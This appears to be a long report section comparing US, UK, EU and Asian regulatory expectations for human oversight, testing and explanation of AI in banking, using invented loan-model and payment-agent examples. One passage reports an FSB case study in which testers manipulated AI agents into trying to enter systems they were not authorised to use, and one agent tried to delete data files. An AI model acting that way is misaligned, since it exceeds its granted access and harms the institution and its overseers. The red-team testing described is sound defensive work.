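The tiers apply less clearly to the loan model. The term "super intelligence" covers conventional AI, and the model makes real-time credit decisions, so it seems to match the Tier 1 example. But the OCC also states that the April principles apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, and that the November framework is "more applicable" to generative and agentic AI. The loan model's main guidance is therefore SR 26-2, which has no tiers and no section on human review. If the bank replaced the model with a generative system that made the same decisions, an examiner would have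 many more questions to ask about human control. The only reason would be the change in technology, despite the OCC's principle that consequences matter more than sophistication.

The tiers are also somewhat circular, because the amount of human oversight helps determine a system's tier, and the tier then suggests how much oversight is appropriate. A bank could have an employee confirm each of the payment agent's transfers, describe the agent as decision support, and claim a lower tier with lighter controls. But if the employee confirms everything without looking, the agent is still acting alone. Crowell & Moring advise banks to be ready to prove any human oversight that their risk ratings depend on.

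The OCC sets no mandatory scoring formula and no fixed controls for each tier, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*. Higher-risk uses "may" warrant tighter limits on autonomy, more substantive human oversight, more testing and stronger fallback plans. Even in Tier 1, a bank could propose strict limits and automatic stops instead of having a person approve each action, and an examiner would have to judge whether those controls were good enough.

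### What counts as meaningful review

The OCC accepts either a human in the loop or a human on the loop, depending on how autonomous the system is and how consequential and reversible its actions are. Morrison Foerster's summary also lists operating volume as a factor.

A bank with a million card payments a day can't have people approve each one, which favours monitoring. But a fault at that volume reaches many customers before anyone notices, which calls for stronger control of some kind. The summary doesn't resolve how volume should affect the choice of controls, but a bank should probably not treat high volume as an excuse for less control overall.

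If a bank does rely on reviewers, the OCC doesn't prescribe how to prove that they have the expertise, information, authority and capacity it looks for. The loan bank could keep the following records:

| Condition | Possible evidence from the loan reviewers |
|---|---|
| Expertise | Their results on planted files with known answers |
| Information | Whether they could open the customer's letter or saw only her score |
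| Authority | How many refusals they reversed without a manager's signature |
| Capacity | Minutes spent on each file, early and late in the shift |

A bank can use approval records to judge how well reviewers catch errors if it has a separate estimate of the model's error rate. Suppose the model gets 2% of 10,000 applications wrong, and reviewers changed only 10 decisions. They corrected at most 10 of the 200 errors, or 5%. Without the estimate, the bank couldn't tell whether reviewers made so few changes because the model was very accurate or because they had stopped reading the applications.

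A bank also needs evidence, beyond a job title, that the person on the loop can stop an AI agent in time. It could stage a fault without warning and time how long the person takes to stop the agent. If that takes 30 minutes and the agent can pay out $12,000 a minute, the bank could lose up to $360,000 first, and the person's authority to intervene would offer little protection.

### State examiners

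State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). Those banks also have a federal supervisor, but many are far below the $30 billion mark, where the April guidance is least relevant. On 16 September 2026, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), the state agencies' national organisation, published its own framework for examining AI.

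Under the CSBS AI framework, state examiners start by asking where an institution uses AI and requesting a list of documents. They then look at governance, the inventory of AI systems and any generative AI. An optional worksheet helps them sort individual uses by risk and decide which need a closer look. According to National Law Review's *CSBS Releases Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Framework for State Examiners*, supplements for lenders and other firms that aren't banks cover vendors, model risk and consumer protection. These supplements matter for small loans because many online lenders are not banks and have no federal bank examiner.

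CSBS calls the framework a "discretionary tool". It sets no new requirements, and each state decides how much of it to use. Some states have also written their own guidance in firmer language. Michigan's regulator expects that decisions involving AI "are not inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious, or unfairly discriminatory", and expects firms to maintain a written AI programme, according to Legal 500's *CSBS Releases AI Supervisory Framework For Regulated Financial Institutions* (2026). In September, Connecticut's Department of Banking told the firms it regulates that it plans to review their AI systems, including senior managers' involvement.

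Michigan's wording protects the individual applicant more directly than the federal guidance does. The loan model can be accurate on average and still give an arbitrary result to a woman on parental leave. An examiner applying Michigan's standard might look for cases like hers, but a federal examiner using SR 26-2 would have little reason to.

### Whether the guidance leaves banks too much to decide

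The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that the April text left bankers to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agents, by themselves. It cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. That growth started from a very small count, since ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, and the figure isn't limited to banks. The complaint is fair, because a bank that bought a payment agent in May 2026 had no federal guidance on models that applied to it, and since November it has had a set of questions without required answers.

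Vague guidance can also penalise careful banks. Suppose one bank spends $200,000 a year testing its chatbot and a competitor spends nothing. Neither has broken an enforceable standard, and for a while the competitor has lower costs. The difference in testing becomes visible only after customers have paid wrong fees or lost money. A minimum requirement, such as a test before launch and a working kill switch for any agent that moves money, would remove the competitor's cost advantage without dictating the details.

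The best argument for flexibility is that a uniform rule would fit most systems badly. Annual validation may be too frequent for a stable scorecard and far too rare for a chatbot whose vendor changes the model every month. Validation also takes a lot of staff time. It took 840 hours in the loan example, so a small bank that repeated it every year for five models would need 4,200 hours, or about two and a half full-time employees. The bank might do better to spend those hours on its one important model. The agencies similarly write that a practice that works at one bank may be ineffective at another.

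Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, reports that regulators think the technology is moving too fast for definitive guidance, but argues that banks must still deal with its risks. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, thinks that examiners already have some of the tools they need, even without new rules. They seem to be using them. According to Crowell & Moring, Reuters reported in October that all three federal agencies were asking banks about AI controls. Supervision may therefore be stricter in practice than the published texts suggest, but outsiders can't easily check because examinations are confidential.

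These arguments support flexible methods better than they support having no minimum requirements. A rule against letting an agent raise its own payment limit wouldn't go out of date when the next model appears, though rules about how to test language models might.

In April 2026 the agencies announced that they would "in the near future" issue a request for information, a public call for comments, on model risk, particularly banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They don't appear to have issued it by early December. The FDIC has published a different request, on its examinations of banks' information technology. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC wants to know how examiners can tell unsafe adoption of technology from properly controlled experiments. That question overlaps with the planned request on AI, but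 the FDIC's request is mostly about security and technology risk.

The agencies have published little evidence on whether human review or documented testing and monitoring of AI works in banks. They could fill this gap by asking banks how many planted errors their reviewers catch, how often an override improves a decision and how long staff take to stop a faulty AI agent. With answers from even 20 large banks, they could set minimum standards based on measured results, or show that such standards are unnecessary.

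## What UK, European and international supervisors ask for

Supervisors outside the United States have written more about what people should do once a bank uses AI. The closest comparison of human oversight with testing is in the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a draft that the board released for comment on 10 June. Of its 12 practices, the ninth covers testing and monitoring and the tenth covers human oversight. The FSB calls the practices a menu and doesn't intend them as an international standard. A bank that follows them still has to obey local law.

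### How much oversight and how much testing

The FSB names the factors that decide how much of each control a system needs. The two lists overlap but differ in some respects:

| Factor | Human oversight | Testing and monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Materiality and risk | Yes | Yes |
| Complexity | Yes | Yes |
| Freedom to act | Yes, as "autonomy" | Yes, as "scope of action" |
| Explainability | Yes | Only under a separate practice |
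| Past performance | No | Yes |
| Recent changes to the system, its data or the outside world | No | Yes |

If the loan model has predicted defaults accurately for three years, the bank can take that into account when it decides how closely to test it, but the FSB doesn't list a good record as a reason for less human oversight. For AI agents, however, the FSB suggests that banks set triggers for moving between forms of oversight, based partly on performance figures. The payment agent could start with a person approving every payment, move to a person approving only large ones after some months of good results, and move back if errors rose.

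A bank may also consider technical feasibility and the effective use of its resources when it chooses a form of oversight. It could argue that it can't spare 397 employees to spend ten seconds looking at each card payment. That argument would be much weaker for an agent that makes only 50 large payments a day.

### Six forms of human oversight

The FSB lists six common forms of oversight and allows others. The examples here apply them to the invented loan model and payment agent.

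| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Human in the loop | An employee approves every loan decision |
| AI in the loop | Software reports a jump in refusals, and an employee investigates |
| Human on the loop | The model decides, and an employee steps in when its confidence is low |
| Human in command | A manager decides which suppliers the agent may pay |
| Kill switch | An employee stops the agent or hands its work to staff |
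| Contestability | A refused customer appeals to a person |

Only the first form involves a person in every decision. The FSB also uses "human on the loop" more broadly than usual, to include cases that the system refers to a person as well as general supervision. A bank that let its model decide every application, but offered an appeal and kept a kill switch, would therefore be using two of the FSB's forms of human oversight.

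The FSB thinks a human in the loop may be appropriate where accuracy matters more than speed, and gives approving a health insurance claim as an example. This assumes that the approver makes decisions more accurate. In the earlier example, a reviewer who caught half of the model's errors still raised the number of wrong decisions from 200 to 394. The FSB's definition of effective oversight requires a tangible benefit, such as better decisions, prevented harm or redress. That reviewer would meet the definition only if the errors he corrected were more harmful than the ones he introduced.

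Meaningful oversight needs people with enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. The US OCC's conditions are similar but don't mention incentives. The FSB suggests rewarding staff for the quality of their oversight decisions, which would change practice at a bank that pays reviewers by the number of files they close. It also wants banks to track overrides and assess whether overseers are doing their job.

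One warning sign is an approver who accepts everything an agent recommends. Suppose that 2% of the payments sent for approval are wrong, and that an attentive approver catches half of these and never rejects a correct one. She rejects 1 payment in 100 on average, so she has about a 13% chance of approving 200 in a row. At 50 payments a day, that is four days' work, and the bank shouldn't accuse an approver of inattention on that evidence. The chance that an attentive approver accepts 500 in a row is below 1%, so after a run that long the bank should check whether the approver is reading the invoices.

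The FSB mentions approval by one or two people for an AI agent's larger payments. If two approvers each catch half of the wrong payments and work independently, together they catch 75%. If the second is less careful because a colleague has already approved the payment, and catches only a fifth of what the first missed, together they catch 60%. The bank then pays twice as much for approval as it would with one approver, and catches ten percentage points more of the wrong payments.

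### Complements, with some substitution

The FSB mostly treats human oversight and testing as complements. It sets out a separate practice for each and doesn't say banks can drop one if they do the other well. Each also depends on the other. If people review only the cases where the model has low confidence, the bank first has to test whether low confidence is a good guide to errors. Tests of generative AI need people because a question can have several acceptable answers, and the FSB suggests using subject experts as evaluators.

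Human oversight can still make up for some weaknesses elsewhere. If a bank can't explain how a model reaches its results, it can examine the outputs more closely, test the model more extensively, or both. If monitoring shows poor results, it can increase oversight until it fixes the problem. If a vendor won't disclose enough about its system, the bank can require stricter approval for certain actions, at least for a time.

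The break-even formula for human review partly supports this approach, since a reviewer has more errors to catch when the model is often wrong. But the reviewer still has to recognise those errors, which is hard when nobody can explain the model. If extra controls can't reduce the risk of an unexplainable system to a level the bank accepts, the bank should consider a more explainable system or one without AI, even if it performs worse. In the loan example, the drop in performance would be small, because the simple scorecard ranked later loans almost as well as the new model.

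In one of the FSB's case studies, a large international bank developed a machine-learning model for its trading business. Tests showed that the new model didn't consistently beat the existing one, which used no AI. The training data also didn't represent the data the model would process in use. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one. An employee approving individual outputs would have been unlikely to notice either problem.

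The FSB also wants people who did not design or develop a system to monitor it after launch. This is firmer than current US guidance, under which a validation is judged by its rigour rather than by reporting lines. The bank should also document who is responsible at each stage, for instance in a table of names and duties. If the loan model misreads incomes after a software update, the table shows who was responsible for noticing.

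The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reads the FSB's June draft as accepting that human review can't keep up with AI agents at scale. The draft supports this in that it accepts that agents may sometimes have to be monitored continuously or by AI, although people remain accountable. But it also suggests human approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside an agent's original scope, and in some cases preventing agents from executing payments directly.

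### The final report of October 2026

The FSB published its final report on 15 October. It kept the 12 practices, which remain voluntary, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). InfoCom's Greek report, *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), says the degree of human oversight still depends on the same five factors. The main changes concern AI agents and include the approval triggers and closer oversight of higher-risk uses mentioned at the start.

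For the payment agent, such triggers might include any payment above $2,000, the first payment to a new supplier and any amount well above what a supplier usually charges. If these catch 50, 15 and 10 payments a day with no overlap, the 75 approvals would take 12.5 hours at ten minutes each, which two employees can manage. None of these triggers would stop the agent from paying familiar suppliers' old $400 invoices again, so the bank would still need the automatic stop for repeated payments.

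The FSB also dropped its suggestion that banks treat agents as "synthetic employees" when adapting staff controls to them. It now tells banks that agents don't reason like people and may interpret a goal in unexpected ways, CNA reports. The old comparison could have misled a bank. A manager who has watched a new employee handle 200 invoices sensibly can expect her to notice if the next one is odd, but the same record is weaker evidence that an agent would notice.

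PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes another warning from the final report, that an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if it gains new tools or receives new prompts. If a bank later let the payment agent read customers' email, it would therefore have to test the agent again and reconsider its approval triggers, even if the underlying model had not changed.

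Testing can find problems before an agent reaches customers, as one case study in the final report shows. According to DIGIT, testers at a large life insurance company manipulated AI agents into trying to enter systems they had no authority to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. An employee who approved only the agents' finished work might never have seen these attempts. The FSB also lists the loss of staff skills among the risks of AI, which is another reason for staff to practise working without the agent now and then.

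### What respondents wanted

The consultation ran until 22 July. The FSB's *Summary of document history* (2026) lists responses from banking associations in the United States, Germany and Spain, insurers' groups and AI companies, among others. The FSB says it made its recommendations on agents firmer because of this feedback, financial firms' growing interest in agents, and the particular risks agents pose.

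The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), which represents large banks and other capital markets firms, welcomed the FSB's work and favoured a proportionate, principles-based approach. Proportionality doesn't settle the dispute about human review, because the loan bank could cite it against either hiring 48 reviewers or spending 840 hours on validation. Choosing between these controls on grounds of proportionality requires measuring how much harm each prevents and what it costs. Certavixx's response, described earlier, was more specific than the GFMA's.

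Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, also broadly agreed with the FSB's account of benefits and risks. Its *Response to Consultation* called the list of risks comprehensive "at the level of the individual institution". The qualification matters because reviewers and validators at one bank cannot easily see a fault that it shares with others. If 50 lenders buy scores from the same credit bureau, each sees only its own part of an error like Equifax's. A supervisor that collected monitoring results from all 50 could find the pattern sooner.

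### SS1/23 in Britain

Britain's main supervisory text on models is SS1/23, a statement by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) that took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements, which excludes many small lenders. Its five principles cover model identification and classification, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures that limit the harm from a model's weaknesses, such as restrictions on its use.

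In SS1/23, the PRA asks banks to test models during development, monitor their performance and revalidate them periodically. It does not ask, as a general rule, for a person to approve each output. It expects more work on models that are more material or complex. When a bank judges complexity, it may consider how easily people can interpret the model and whether its designers or data could have introduced bias.

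The PRA's definition of a model is broader than the American one. It includes methods with qualitative output, so a system that writes text can fall within it, while the US agencies left generative AI out of their April guidance. The PRA also wants banks to consider applying the relevant controls to complex rules that aren't models but have a material effect on business decisions. A simple rule like Earnest's automatic refusal of some non-citizens might not be covered, because it isn't complex.

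The PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23 is not itself a rule, but the PRA can act under its binding rules on governance and risk control if a British bank manages its models badly. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes SS1/23 as a "live supervisory expectation with enforcement bite", and notes that the PRA has added no AI-specific rules. For an ordinary loan model, SS1/23 probably puts more pressure on a bank than the unenforceable US guidance does.

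### Named senior managers

British regulators also hold senior managers personally accountable. Under the Senior Managers Regime, each of a bank's most senior people has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a regulatory requirement in that person's area, the regulator can take action against them, but it must show that they failed to take the steps someone in their position could reasonably have been expected to take. SS1/23 builds on this by asking banks to give a senior manager overall responsibility for model risk management.

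The senior manager responsible for the loan system doesn't have to read any applications. If a software update caused the model to misread 5,000 incomes in a year, the regulator would ask whether she had made sure that someone compared incomes before and after the update, whether she had paid for enough monitoring staff, and what she had done about earlier warnings. The PRA asked similar questions after TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018 and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 it fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank properly supervised its main outside supplier.

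The regime partly answers Green's objection about misplaced blame, because it puts responsibility closer to the people who chose the system. It does less for refused customers, because they don't get a hearing or a loan when a regulator fines a manager years later.

Personal liability could also lead a manager to require human approval of every loan because it looks careful, even if reviewers add more errors than they remove. She would have better evidence that she took reasonable steps if she measured the reviewers' performance first.

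The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reconsidered these arrangements in its Mills Review of AI in retail finance, launched in January 2026. The Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, will both stay unchanged. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expects the FCA to clarify how both apply to autonomous AI. Managers need that clarification because steps that are reasonable for a conventional model may not be enough for an agent.

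The Mills Review also describes an "autonomy spectrum" with five roles for people, according to TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*. At one end, a person uses AI as a tool. Further along, people and AI plan and act together, and then AI compares options and makes recommendations. Towards the other end, people set boundaries, grant permissions and oversee results. The review expects AI to do more of the work by 2030, but that forecast doesn't show that the later roles are safe.

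In October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice, which it updated on 1 December. According to the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), the examples come from its contact with firms, its supervisory work and its schemes for testing AI. They may help a manager decide what counts as a reasonable step, but the FCA has made no new AI rules.

### Doubts among British firms and officials

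Chief risk officers discussed AI at PRA roundtables in October 2025. The February 2026 summary records some doubts among participating firms about keeping a human in the loop, but the Bank of England did not endorse those doubts by recording them. The firms know from experience how reviewers behave, but they also pay the reviewers' wages and so have an interest in concluding that they need fewer. Results from testing reviewers on planted files with known answers would be more persuasive than the firms' opinions.

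Some officials also doubt the value of human checks on individual outputs. Risk.net reported that Bank of England and FSB executives want firms to make someone responsible for the whole process, which fits the Senior Managers Regime well. Their criticism concerned generative AI and doesn't necessarily apply to a conventional loan model. Comments to a trade publication also don't change banks' obligations, and the FSB kept human in the loop on its list of acceptable forms of oversight.

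### The European Central Bank

Banks in the euro area that use their own statistical models to rate borrowers when they calculate their capital must complement those models with human judgement and oversight. This is a binding rule under the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation. People must review the ratings to find and limit errors caused by the models' weaknesses, and must take account of relevant information that the models don't use. The bank must also document how it combines people's judgements with the models' results.

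This is close to the argument for letting a reviewer read the employer's letter, but the regulation doesn't require a person to approve each rating before the bank lends. The regulation is mainly about capital, and it affects lending decisions indirectly because the ratings must also play an essential part in approving credit.

The ECB explains how it applies the rules on such models in a guide, which it revised in July 2025 to cover machine learning. It expects machine-learning models to be adequately explainable and to perform well enough to justify their complexity. The invented loan model might fail the second condition, because it beat the scorecard by only one percentage point on the later loans.

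The ECB has also held workshops with banks that use AI in credit and fraud detection, and reported on them in February 2026. Supervisors can learn from the report what banks do, but it does not set requirements. If a bank divides responsibility for AI as poorly as Machado describes, a reviewer may notice a fault and not know whom to tell.

Credit and fraud also need different kinds of oversight. The FSB found that banks use AI widely in fraud detection and credit risk but are more cautious about using it for core financial decisions in customer-facing business, partly because they find the systems hard to explain. A cardholder can confirm a blocked payment within minutes, but someone refused a loan because of a model's error may never find out. This is a reason to give borrowers better access to a person, even though card payments are far more numerous.

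### Hong Kong and Singapore

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) has made one of the most direct requests for human involvement. In an August 2024 circular on consumer protection, it told banks to keep a human in the loop during the early stage of using generative AI with customers, with a person retaining control of decision-making so that the system's output is accurate and not misleading. The HKMA also asked banks, where possible, to let customers opt out of generative AI and request human intervention. Where that isn't possible, banks should give customers a way to request a review.

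Checking every answer is more practical at an "early stage", when the bank can limit how many customers use the system. If the fee chatbot gave 10,000 answers a day and each took an employee a minute to check, the bank would need 24 people. If it launched the chatbot to a small group of customers who asked 1,000 questions a day, it would need three. If 1% of those answers were wrong and the employees caught half of the errors, in 20 working days they would stop 100 wrong answers and give the bank a record of real errors for improving its tests.

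Used this way, human review is also a form of testing, and the bank can reduce it once it has enough evidence. The circular sets no length for the early stage, so the bank should decide in advance what results would end it. The bank shouldn't rely on the employees' count of errors alone, because they missed as many as they caught. A second, slower check of a random sample would give a better estimate of the error rate. The HKMA also asks banks, in principles published in 2019, to validate AI before use and keep reviewing it afterwards.

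The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) takes an approach closer to the FSB's. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines on AI risk that would have financial firms rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. The rating would determine how strictly the firm applies controls such as human oversight, testing, monitoring and change management. Reliance falls if a person makes the final decision, so a nominal reviewer could make a use look safer than it is, as with the OCC's tiers.

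In its 2018 principles for fairness and accountability, MAS had already asked firms to hold AI-driven decisions to at least the same ethical standards as human decisions, and to give customers ways to appeal and request a review. The comparison with human decisions is a useful standard for the loan bank. If its 48 reviewers treat similar applicants differently, the bank can't assume that human decisions are fairer, but it also can't excuse a discriminatory model by pointing to biased employees.

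The table compares the main documents.

| Body | Document | Status | Human involvement | Testing and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSB | Sound practices, final report of October 2026 | Voluntary international guidance | Depends on risk and other factors; agents need set triggers for approval | In proportion to materiality and risk |
| PRA | SS1/23, in force since May 2024 | Guidance, backed by binding rules on governance | A senior manager answers for model risk; no general call to approve each output | Development tests, independent validation, monitoring and revalidation |
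| PRA and FCA | Senior Managers Regime | Law and binding rules | Named managers must take reasonable steps in their areas | No fixed tests, but poor testing can be evidence of a failure |
| EU, with the ECB as supervisor of large banks | Capital Requirements Regulation | Law, for models used to calculate capital | People review ratings and add relevant information the model lacks | Regular validation; the ECB's guide adds expectations on machine learning |
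| HKMA | Circular on generative AI, August 2024 | Guidance | Human in the loop at the early stage of customer-facing use; opt-out or review | Validation and review under the separate 2019 principles |
| MAS | Proposed AI risk guidelines, November 2025 | Consultation on guidance | Depends on impact, complexity and reliance | Testing, monitoring and management of changes, set by the same rating |

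## Where the law requires a person or an explanation

Supervisors mostly let a bank adjust its controls to the risk, so good test results can justify lighter controls. But a bank owes some legal duties to the person its decision affects, and good test results don't reduce them. These duties apply even if an excellent model has correctly refused that person.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on the use of personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so the loan model's refusals clearly fall under Article 22.

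It is harder to say when a decision is "solely" automated. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that token human involvement isn't enough to take a decision out of this category. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If the loan bank automatically refuses every applicant who scores above 12% and sends those between 8% and 12% to a reviewer, only the automatic refusals are solely automated, provided the reviewer really reads the files.

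A bank may make solely automated decisions of this kind if they are necessary for a contract with the customer, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the customer has explicitly consented. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health data. The contract exception seems to fit lending, but it is debatable whether automation is "necessary" when 48 reviewers could make the same decisions. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed clarifying that the exception can apply even if a person could have made the decision. Consent is also a doubtful basis, because a customer who can't get the loan without agreeing may have had no real choice.

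A bank that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the customer obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. She has to use these rights herself, after the refusal. Under Article 22, the bank therefore needs someone who can reopen any automatic refusal, but it doesn't need a person to read every application.

For consumer loans, the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive goes further. Member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026. It gives borrowers a right to human intervention whenever their creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person made the final decision. The lender also has to tell refused applicants about this right.

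### The SCHUFA ruling and bought-in scores

SCHUFA is a German company that sells lenders scores predicting whether people will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to court in Wiesbaden.

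The Wiesbaden court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating a score could be an automated decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that it is one if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

The CJEU worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain anything, and the bank could not explain a score it hadn't calculated. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that it was not obvious that a score is a "decision", and that the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's account of how lenders use it. The ruling therefore doesn't make every credit score an automated decision.

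Boardman and Lölfing write in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* that a credit agency makes automated decisions when lenders rely heavily on its scores. A bank that buys scores therefore has to know how heavily it relies on them. Suppose 1,000 applicants fall below the agency's suggested minimum. If the bank refuses 985 of them, the score largely determines the result, and the agency needs a legal ground for calculating it. If the bank approves 400 because of their income or account history, the score is much less likely to count as an automated decision. The CJEU set no percentage for heavy reliance. Having an employee sign each refusal may not change the score's legal status if the employee just follows it.

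The bank also depends on the agency having a legal ground for its scoring. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring, and noted that the Wiesbaden court had serious doubts. A bank that uses a score it buys as one of many inputs could replace it more easily, but the bank's own automatic refusals would still fall under Article 22.

In the same judgment, the CJEU read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which a company can breach even if nobody complains. It also said that a national law authorising solely automated decisions must contain safeguards, including sound statistical methods, measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination, and the right to human intervention and to challenge the result. Under such a law, a bank can't offer better testing in place of access to a person, or the reverse.

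### What an explanation has to contain

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. Yet the information it sent her suggested her credit standing was very good.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand either. The company must explain the system even if it is complex. An expert appointed by a Vienna court had taken a different approach and wanted CK, the claimant, to receive the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores produced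 by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose the loan customer's income averaged $1,900 a month over the past four months. If the bank reruns the model and finds that an average of $2,500 would have lowered her score from 12% to 9.8%, below the cut-off, it can tell her so in one sentence.

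The bank might also find that she would have passed if she had owed $1,200 less on her credit cards. Both explanations are true, but only the one about income is likely to remind her of her employer's letter. The ruling doesn't settle which changes a company must mention, so a careful bank would give several.

To give such an explanation months later, the bank needs her original inputs and the version of the model it used to refuse her. The decision log it keeps for validation and monitoring therefore also helps it meet this duty.

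A company can't refuse to explain a decision simply by claiming that the explanation would reveal a trade secret. If Dun & Bradstreet believes it would, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access in such cases. A bank that buys a model should therefore make sure its contract requires the vendor to help explain individual results.

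The right can be slow to enforce, and few people would pursue a case for years over a $3,000 loan. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, and she was still trying to enforce that decision when the CJEU ruled in February 2025.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the EU's general law on AI. It classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The examples in the table come from the invented loan bank.

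| What the overseer must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally | She knows that the model averages only four months of income, and sees a jump in refusals |
| Stay aware of automation bias | She checks how often she missed errors in planted files |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that 88 of 100 applicants with a score of 12% would repay |
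| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She approves the customer after reading the letter |
| Interrupt the system | She stops automatic refusals after a faulty update |

The overseer must be able to do all this, but she doesn't have to approve every decision. The amount of oversight depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and how the bank uses it. The Act requires people to confirm individual results for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act has no similar rule for credit.

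A human on the loop could therefore be enough under Article 14, as long as she can reverse decisions and stop the system. The bank must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These conditions resemble the OCC's for a meaningful reviewer but are legally binding.

The Act also requires much of what defenders of testing and monitoring want. Developers have to manage risks, check their data, test the system against measures chosen in advance, document it and keep monitoring it after launch. A bank that uses the system has to monitor it too, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. A bank that built its own system has both sets of duties. A refused applicant can ask the bank to explain the system's role in the decision, even if a person made the final choice.

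None of these high-risk duties applies to credit scoring yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reported in July. A system already in use on that date is generally covered only once its design changes significantly. A bank that launched its model in November 2027 might avoid Article 14 until it significantly changed the model's design.

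AI that detects financial fraud is exempt from the credit-scoring category, so the model that blocks about 2,000 genuine card payments a day isn't high-risk on that ground. The exemption makes sense when a customer can lift the block with a text message, but less sense when a frozen account leaves her unable to pay rent. Article 22 of the GDPR has no general exemption for fraud detection, although its preamble mentions fraud monitoring as something national law may authorise.

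### The United Kingdom since February 2026

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of that version with four new articles on automated decisions, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as one from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

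A British bank no longer needs to show that an automatic refusal is necessary for a contract or that the customer consented to it, unless the decision uses sensitive data. This exception could affect the loan model, because if the bank asked about maternity leave and let the model use the answer, it might be processing health data. If a person read the employer's letter instead, the restriction on automated decisions would not apply, but the bank would still have to handle the letter lawfully.

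In return for this freedom, the bank must tell the customer about the decision and let her respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law in Britain and was due to become the Information Commission on 30 September 2026. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), a draft published in March, says that a general privacy notice is not enough and that a refused borrower might need to know which data the system used, what period they covered and which risk factors it found.

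The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), another part of the draft, involvement would count only if a trained person with the authority to change the result considers the relevant data before the bank applies the decision. This has to happen for every decision, so designing the model or checking a sample doesn't count. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's decisions are solely automated because its system raises credit limits automatically and a person looks only at cases that customers challenge.

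Checking a sample of decisions also doesn't satisfy the right to human intervention, because the customer must be able to start a review herself. The reviewer must consider any new evidence she provides, such as the employer's letter.

Under the British definition, if the loan bank's 48 reviewers are meaningfully involved in every refusal, refused applicants lose the Act's right to a second look by a person. A customer whose reviewer made a mistake after ten minutes with her file then has fewer rights than one refused by a machine. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive avoids this because its right to review also covers decisions that are only partly automated.

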